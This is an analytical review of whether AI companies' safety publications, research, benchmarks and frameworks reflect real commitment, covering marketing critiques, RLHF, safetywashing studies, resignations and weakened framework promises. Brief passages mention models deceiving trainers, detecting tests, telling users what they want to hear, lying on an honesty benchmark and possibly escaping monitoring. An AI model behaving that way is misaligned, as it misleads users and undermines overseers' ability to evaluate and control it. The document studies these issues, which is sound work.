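If safety publications were mainly meant to manage reputation, their wording might show it. De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *What is Safety?*. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and worked from the top 25 results for each company, excluding irrelevant pages. The collection contained 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and only nine help or research documents. Two researchers independently coded samples and compared their results to develop a list of recurring themes, and one then coded the whole collection.

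The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language creates and maintains power. It covers omissions and unstated assumptions as well as explicit claims.

De and colleagues found that the companies presented safety as a responsibility they shared with users, governments and civil society, but were much vaguer about who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies stressed their expertise and internal committees, and welcomed regulation within limits. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", while Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies also described safety as a process that nobody can complete before release, which is partly true and gives them an excuse when something goes wrong.

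Comparisons with aviation and nuclear power were common. They make AI companies sound well regulated, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests, while outside inspectors with legal powers oversee aircraft and reactors.

This is good evidence of how the companies want the public to see them, but weak evidence of their motives, because the researchers had no comparison group. A committed company would also stress its expertise, ask for well-designed rules and admit that testing can't find everything. Both kinds of company in the earlier example would write most of these sentences, so reading them should barely change an observer's mind.

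The sample may also have made the companies look more concerned with image than they are. A keyword search of a company's website tends to find pages written for a general audience, and over a third of the collection was opinion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study internal documents and that other readers might interpret the texts differently. They also use "safety" broadly, to cover inclusion and equal access, so some of their criticism would apply even to a company that had greatly reduced catastrophic risk. They finished collecting documents by July 2025, before the incidents of the following year.

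*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) combined close reading with computer analysis of OpenAI's public documents. It found that talk of safety and risk dominated, and that OpenAI did not apply the frameworks or vocabulary of academic and activist work on AI ethics. That might be ethics washing, a possibility the paper discusses, or OpenAI's staff might consider catastrophe the more important problem. Counting words cannot distinguish between these explanations.

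### Whether warnings of danger are a sales pitch

Some critics argue that even the companies' warnings are advertising, because a product that could threaten civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Others suspect that companies talk about extinction to distract from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms should be allowed to build advanced AI.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in a 2026 Straits Times article, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, that AI companies' warnings about their products serve as advertising. In 2019 OpenAI said that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, but later released it anyway. Olson writes that the only result was more curiosity about the company. She sees a similar pattern in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the company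 was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, offered it to selected companies and publicised the decision with a slick video. Olson adds that studies since the 1940s have found that people can be more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their own case.

This theory explains why a warning might be good for business, but many of the people who share the worry have nothing to sell. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 1,500 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences, most of them academics, about half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI, have both campaigned on the danger, and Hinton left Google to do so. Daniel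 Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares when he left and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which by Spence's test is a far more convincing signal of concern than a press release.

The founders also expressed these fears before they had AI companies to promote, so they are unlikely to have invented the fears to raise a share price. Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called for government regulation in a second post soon afterwards.

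An older version of the accusation was that Elon Musk warned about AI to increase sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records this claim and replies that he had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first made it. The timing is useful evidence against the claim, but the amount is less impressive because $10 million is not much to a billionaire.

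Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the leading developers discourage current employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by refusing permission. This counts against the theory that companies use fear to sell their products, since a company doing that would presumably let its most frightened employees talk. But it is compatible with the broader charge that companies carefully manage their image, because a company protecting its reputation would want to control what those employees said.

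A narrower and more plausible accusation is that companies choose when and how to express a real fear so that it also helps them. GPT-2 fits this reasonably well, but Mythos is harder to dismiss. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. The document would have cost little by the standards of a frontier developer, but restricting sales could cost a great deal. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that competition soon reduces the profit on a new model, so every week of delay shortens the brief period in which the developer can recover its costs. Anthropic could offset some of the loss through its selected partners and publicity. Olson herself admits that the warning is hard to judge without access to the model.

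Suspicion that warnings are marketing can itself be dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing developers that each receive private evidence of a danger and must decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to share what they know. Each has reason to suspect the other of exaggerating to slow it down. In the model, even compelling warnings can fail to produce joint action, and a developer that shares only its most alarming evidence can destroy trust in the rest. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself. If companies have used danger as publicity, they may find it harder to convince others of a serious danger.

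### Sincere belief and effective action

The early warnings and resignations cited against the marketing theory show that many AI executives probably believe what they say. They don't show whether the companies' safety work is effective. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a related complaint about the gap between Amodei's conduct and the catastrophes he describes in a 20,000-word essay.

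Motives still matter because outsiders see few of a company's decisions. They can't check every shortcut in training or every warning a manager ignored, so they have to predict how the company behaves in private from what it does in public. A company that cares only about its reputation can be reasonably safe wherever customers, journalists or independent testers would notice a failure, but it has much less reason to be careful with a powerful model that only its own staff use.

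## The case that it adds to the danger or works on the wrong problem

Some critics think AI companies' safety research adds to the danger. They argue that research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable or easier to sell, and that a respected safety team helps a reckless company recruit staff and reassure officials. Another criticism is that studying today's models will not help anyone control much more powerful ones. People often treat these as a single argument, but a person can accept one and reject the others.

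### Training on human feedback

The usual example of safety research that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He joined full-time in 2017 and considered testing the idea with feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. His first attempt with a language model was not promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team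 and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough. People struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might fail. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could study its failures and move on to harder methods, such as debate.

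Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, worked as a conversational assistant, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He had seen comparisons of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF, that suggested the gains from RLHF were real but modest.

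Nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF. Habryka cited Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which he considered commercially hopeless, as an example of what companies would have built instead, but he was relying on another commentator's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days. Habryka thought the damage was larger, because the new money was more likely than other AI spending to go directly towards general intelligence. He guessed that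 each new dollar would speed up progress three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI spending.

Christiano also argued that, increasingly, someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. This is a weak defence, because someone else would then also have provided most of the safety benefits. When a commenter raised a similar objection, Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently still matters. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit, so allowing for what others would have done makes both smaller without showing which is larger.

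RLHF is probably the critics' best example of safety research that also makes models better assistants. Other safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, does not have that effect. Christiano expects safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up that progress.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

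A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a safety benchmark's scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and report the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues investigated how often this could happen.

They began by giving each model a single score for general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and similar abilities, and put the results in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the set of weights, w, that spreads the models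 out as much as possible when applied to their results:

capability score of model i = B(i,1) × w(1) + B(i,2) × w(2) + … + B(i,12) × w(12)

This one score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Scores ranged from 4.85 for the large Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scoring where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, and with d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

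ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For example, suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared differences in rank total 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, and its second column gives the correlation with the estimated computing power used in training.

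| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
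| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% | −91.1% |

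Researchers use the QuALITY and GPQA benchmarks to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined often measure general capability. On some of the benchmarks, more capable models tended to be less safe.

It was hard to guess from a benchmark's subject whether more capable models would score higher. They did on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, but not on MACHIAVELLI, which tests behavior. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, scores on ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability. The correlation was 76.8% on the version that supplies enough information to answer correctly, and Google DeepMind has reported results on that version as evidence of safety.

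The choice of calibration measure also matters, because some measures partly reward accuracy. The Brier score, a common one, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right (1) or wrong (0). A model that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the first model looks far better calibrated than the second. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

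A property can be important even if the correlation is high. Truthful models are better than untruthful ones, and a superhuman system that misled people could be catastrophic. But the correlation suggests that the property will improve as companies build more capable models, so research aimed at it may add little. Of the five steps from a finding to lower risk, the counterfactual is the weak one. A low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

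These correlations may be different for the systems that companies sell now, because the models tested were openly available ones from 2024 or earlier. Developers that can afford larger models may also do more safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together even if one did not cause the other. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not yet been through the training that turns them into assistants. In those models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability.

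In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently, so a company could choose a flattering one without falsifying anything. The researchers also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

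Some benchmarks have become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a single score. On three of its sets of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Other benchmarks are too simple for the way people now use AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed safety benchmarks and found that 143 of them, or 68%, tested only isolated exchanges with a model.

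Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, need different tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how rarely models completed harmful tasks with how well they recognised harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work. The two were almost unrelated across the full set of models, so a model that judges other agents well is not necessarily a safe agent itself.

### Recruits, consciences and regulators

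The argument about legitimacy applies even to excellent research. Engineers who worry about AI may feel better about building it if skilled colleagues are working on safety. Having safety researchers on staff also makes it easier for a company to recruit idealists and reassure officials.

One critic complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, about the OpenAI and Anthropic positions on its job board. He said that applicants got no warning about the companies' role in the AI race, and that some of the jobs had little to do with safety. He also thought the companies would use their safety work to market themselves as responsible. 80,000 Hours removed one listing but kept most of the others.

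Another participant asked him whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Employees can see what is happening inside, leave a written record of their concerns and blow the whistle if the company is reckless. Engineers may also take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. The critic accepted that this might justify the jobs if employees spoke out, but he doubted they would.

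Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares makes his concern more credible, as Daniel Kokotajlo's sacrifice did for his.

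Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by the Greek news site Reporter. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises him as saying that the work is inadequate given the pressure the companies are under. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but expected racing to eventually force it to cut corners.

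His career supports part of the legitimacy argument. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety helped attract him, and he went there to make models more capable. But he had been doing the same kind of work at OpenAI, so his move did not add a researcher to the race. To show that safety teams speed up the whole industry, critics would need evidence about people who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry.

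Coxon also described how people justify staying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he objected to the belief that a company should hurry to solve alignment itself. He thought doing so should require extraordinary confidence that no better course was available.

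Two of his colleagues replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk but worried about future ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

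None of this seems to have reassured officials. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of the people building AI and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause its development. Hubinger's warning carried weight because he does safety research at Anthropic, and an outsider with the same opinion would have attracted much less attention. But employees who alarm the public can still help their company grow. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

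The experiments in which voluntary environmental programmes weakened demand for regulation probably support the legitimacy argument better than any evidence about AI staff. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI safety teams, and the events of September suggest that these teams could either weaken or strengthen demand for regulation.

### Whether lessons from today's models carry over

A company could avoid both kinds of harm and still study the wrong problem. In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* (2026), Liron Shapira compares company safety research to psychoanalysis. He says researchers put a model in contrived situations, record its personality and quirks, and try to predict how later models will behave. He thinks this works only because today's AI is primitive.

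His argument depends on an analogy with computers. Engineers once had to think about the physical details of vacuum tubes to predict what a computer would do, but modern hardware is so reliable that programmers can ignore the transistors. Shapira expects AI to mature in the same way, until a superintelligent system is so good at steering events towards its goals that the details of how it was built no longer help anyone predict its behaviour. He concludes that researchers should work out what a superintelligence would look like if it did what people want, before somebody builds one that doesn't.

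Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on AI that is strong enough to do so.

Shapira's analogy is weaker than this. Programmers can ignore transistors because engineers designed chips to follow exact logical rules, but nobody designs a trained model's goals that way. Even if a superintelligent system pursued its goals with perfect efficiency, its training would still have influenced those goals, so research on how training produces goals could remain useful after the quirks had disappeared. Shapira also claims that AI companies no longer mention the real problem, but this is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's reply to Coxon.

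The concern about having only one attempt is harder to answer, especially since models can often detect when they are being tested. Coxon told Axios that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Good behaviour in a test may prove less as models become more capable.

Christiano replies that researchers cannot test ideas about systems that do not exist, but they can build a basic method, find out where it fails and improve it. He accepts that if the whole approach is impractical, most of its benefits are not real. But he argues that most of the predicted failures begin at some unknown point above human ability, and that it is an open question whether simple countermeasures would prevent a model from deceiving its trainers. He thinks the existing arguments show that such deception is plausible but do not justify 90% confidence in it. Methods that work on slightly superhuman systems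 could then help with the harder problems, perhaps by letting those systems do much of the research. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for something similar.

Researchers can test part of this dispute by measuring how well safeguards work as models grow. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on problems that persist or get worse with scale. In their own data, for example, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If a safeguard gets weaker with each larger model, it probably won't work on a superintelligence. A safeguard that holds up across a thousandfold increase in computing power is more promising, although it could still fail at the point that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

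### When the effect turns negative

Some invented figures show how much each side has to prove. Suppose that a company's safety programme directly lowers total catastrophic risk by 0.5%, and that the risk rises by 0.05% for every week sooner that powerful AI arrives, because the world has less time to prepare. The programme then does more harm than good if it makes powerful AI arrive more than ten weeks sooner.

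Christiano's highest estimate of the speed-up from ChatGPT's release, four weeks, would add 0.2%. Multiplying that by three, the low end of Habryka's range for the new investment, gives 0.6%, which makes the effect negative. People who disagree only about that multiplier can therefore disagree about whether the research should have happened. A project with no commercial use would cause almost no speed-up, so the argument would hardly matter.

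The legitimacy that a safety programme gives a company could have a larger effect than the programme's direct benefit. If a strict law would reduce catastrophic risk by 20%, and the programme lowers the chance of that law from 30% to 25%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20% = 1%, twice the direct benefit. If warnings from the company's researchers instead raise the chance to 35%, the expected gain is 1%. The quality of the research may matter less to this effect than whether the researchers are free to publish alarming results and discuss them publicly.

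If Shapira's argument is correct, safety research has no direct benefit to offset any harm it does. The argument doesn't by itself show that the research has a negative effect. But someone who accepts it should oppose even high-quality safety research that slightly speeds up AI or makes officials slightly less worried, unless the researchers' warnings do enough good to make up for the harm.

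## What safety frameworks bind companies to, and which promises were kept

A safety framework is the closest thing a frontier developer has to a written promise about catastrophic risk. It is a better test of commitment than a research paper because outsiders can compare it with what the company later did. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document". Both companies have since rewritten some of their most important promises.

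### How the frameworks spread

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025. Six that made the promise had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more came close, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

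xAI met its deadline only in form. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version came six months later, writes Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher wrote the article for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that looks for changes to and violations of companies' safety policies. Her examples are useful, but they are not a fair sample of how often companies keep their word.

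The spread of frameworks could be the race to the top that Anthropic hoped for, or companies could be copying a kind of document that is easy to produce. Some evidence suggests that companies did borrow ideas from each other. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped inform its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Several developers also added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

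But copying an outline is easy. In a race to the top, companies should also copy their rivals' most demanding provisions.

### What the texts require

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) calls one assessment of the twelve frameworks the most thorough to date. Its assessors adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and grouped the results into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, or about 34% overall.

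Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table shows the five best-known frontier developers. Its bottom row shows the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision published by any of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
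| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The frameworks were best at setting out who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They were much weaker at defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check, and no company scored above 25% on that. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for measures against a loss of human control was 6%.

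One defense of the low scores is that the field is young. Aviation and nuclear regulators had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a language model will help cause a pandemic. The assessors accept much of this, calling their criteria aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural at this stage.

The bottom row of the table compares the companies only with one another, which partly answers the objection. A typical company could triple its score by adopting promises that its peers have already made. The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where even the combined best provisions score only 39%, so the methods may not exist yet. It is weakest for governance, because boards, risk officers and auditors are familiar from banking, and AI companies have between them already promised most of what the assessors wanted. Yet the median governance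 score is 20%, which looks more like unwillingness than inexperience and is evidence against a race to the top.

The 54% may still exaggerate what is practical. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies in the table, and a company with no dangerous models can easily promise a great deal. One of the groups behind the assessment also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company that publishes little would score worse than a careless one with a well-written policy.

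Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this comparison of framework texts, but the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also considers research and conduct, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in the index's December 2025 edition, a C+. Both assessments put these two companies at the top, but neither gives them a high score.

### Who can overrule the safety staff

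*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much freedom the framework leaves to the people who run the company, which a score can't show. It uses a method from the study of design that looks at affordances, the things an object makes possible for a particular user. A low wall, for example, makes it possible to sit down. For each passage of the framework, the researchers asked whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action, and for whom.

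The researchers found that the framework contains requests but no demands. They also compared it with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and concluded that it gave low priority to evaluating 21 of them.

The figure of 21 is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI left out most of the items on the list on purpose. It restricted its framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the list includes unequal performance across groups, environmental harm and the economic devaluation of human work. The lack of demands is also partly a result of the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, but this is true of every other company policy, including good ones.

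More usefully, they found that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, can not only reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations but also appoint its members, control its resources and make decisions without it. Only the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's framework therefore guarantees that somebody will write down any safety case against a release and that the board can find out about it. This has some value, especially if the documents later reach a court or a newspaper, but the framework does not bind a determined chief executive with a compliant board.

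### Four disputes over whether a promise applied

The earliest broad record of AI companies' conduct covers voluntary commitments that predate most safety frameworks. Seven companies made these commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had publicly done to meet them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Some of those eleven probably protect their weights well but don't say so, since publishing security details helps attackers, but this justification for silence is weaker for most of the other promises.

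In disputes about the frameworks, companies tend to argue that a promise did not apply rather than deny making it.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelling it experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Millions of people can use an experimental model, so the label did little to reduce any risks the report was meant to describe. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

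A similar argument followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests and found the update safe to launch. She suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later with its own report. Even if she is right, Google may have kept its promise, because its framework commits it to run evaluations but not to publish the results.

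xAI had a clearer rule and a worse excuse. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. But a coding model often acts with little supervision, which gives its users more reason to care whether it lies. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

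The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is the most instructive because it depends on how a few words are read. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these protections only for models that can also act alone over long periods.

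The text provides some basis for this. The table column describing the danger does mention long-range autonomy, and explains that a model with both abilities could escape OpenAI's monitoring. However, the column listing the required safeguards, where a reader would normally look for the company's obligations, contains no such condition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

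Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards are required only once a model has long-range autonomy. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. If nobody can reliably tell when a model has it, the requirement may never take effect. A cautious company would assume its model had the ability until it could reliably test for it.

The critics overstated one point by treating the model's release to customers as a breach in itself. The disputed entry concerns use inside the company. That makes the case more important for catastrophic risk, because outsiders see so little of internal deployment. No independent body could rule on the question, and the model stayed on sale during the dispute.

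Companies have kept other promises, which attract less attention. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it had finished testing, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Nobody has counted kept and broken framework promises together. In the available cases, companies tend to follow the procedures and publish the reports, but interpret a rule narrowly when it would delay a product.

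### Measuring the revisions

A company that dislikes a rule in its framework can publish a new version instead of breaking or reinterpreting the rule. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. For each commitment in the older version, he recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it in the newer one. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's announcement or list of changes would have learned about any change.

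Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as an improvement, the share of changes for the worse drops to about 48%. But new commitments vary greatly in value, and ten new reporting duties would not make up for the loss of a promise to stop.

In their own accounts of their revisions, the companies failed to identify 64% of significant changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. For 30% of the changes, they did not mention even the general subject. They left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

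These percentages are less reliable than they look, because Zhu designed the coding rules himself, language models did most of the first round of coding, and no other person coded the texts independently. When two other models coded a sample, their results matched his well on which commitments had changed, but much less well on whether the company had announced the change. I'd therefore trust the exact share of unannounced changes less than the finding that most changes to existing promises weakened them. Zhu also doesn't claim that anyone hid changes deliberately. People who write a list of changes may just remember the ones they were proud of.

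The table gives some examples of old and new wording.

| Company and versions | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Work with outside evaluators if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for AI research set at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
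| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted outside experts unredacted publications |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | No training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors |

The Google DeepMind change is small, but it replaces the only number with the word "substantially". The new threshold is harder to check than a doubling in the speed of AI research, because people could argue indefinitely about what counts as substantial. When Google announced this version, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Its next revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

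### OpenAI's revision and the clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the April 2025 revision brought "stronger requirements". Zhu counted two strengthened commitments, ten new ones and thirty that OpenAI had weakened, removed or relocated. OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise about outside access. The company did announce that it would no longer use this framework to manage the risk of AI persuasion.

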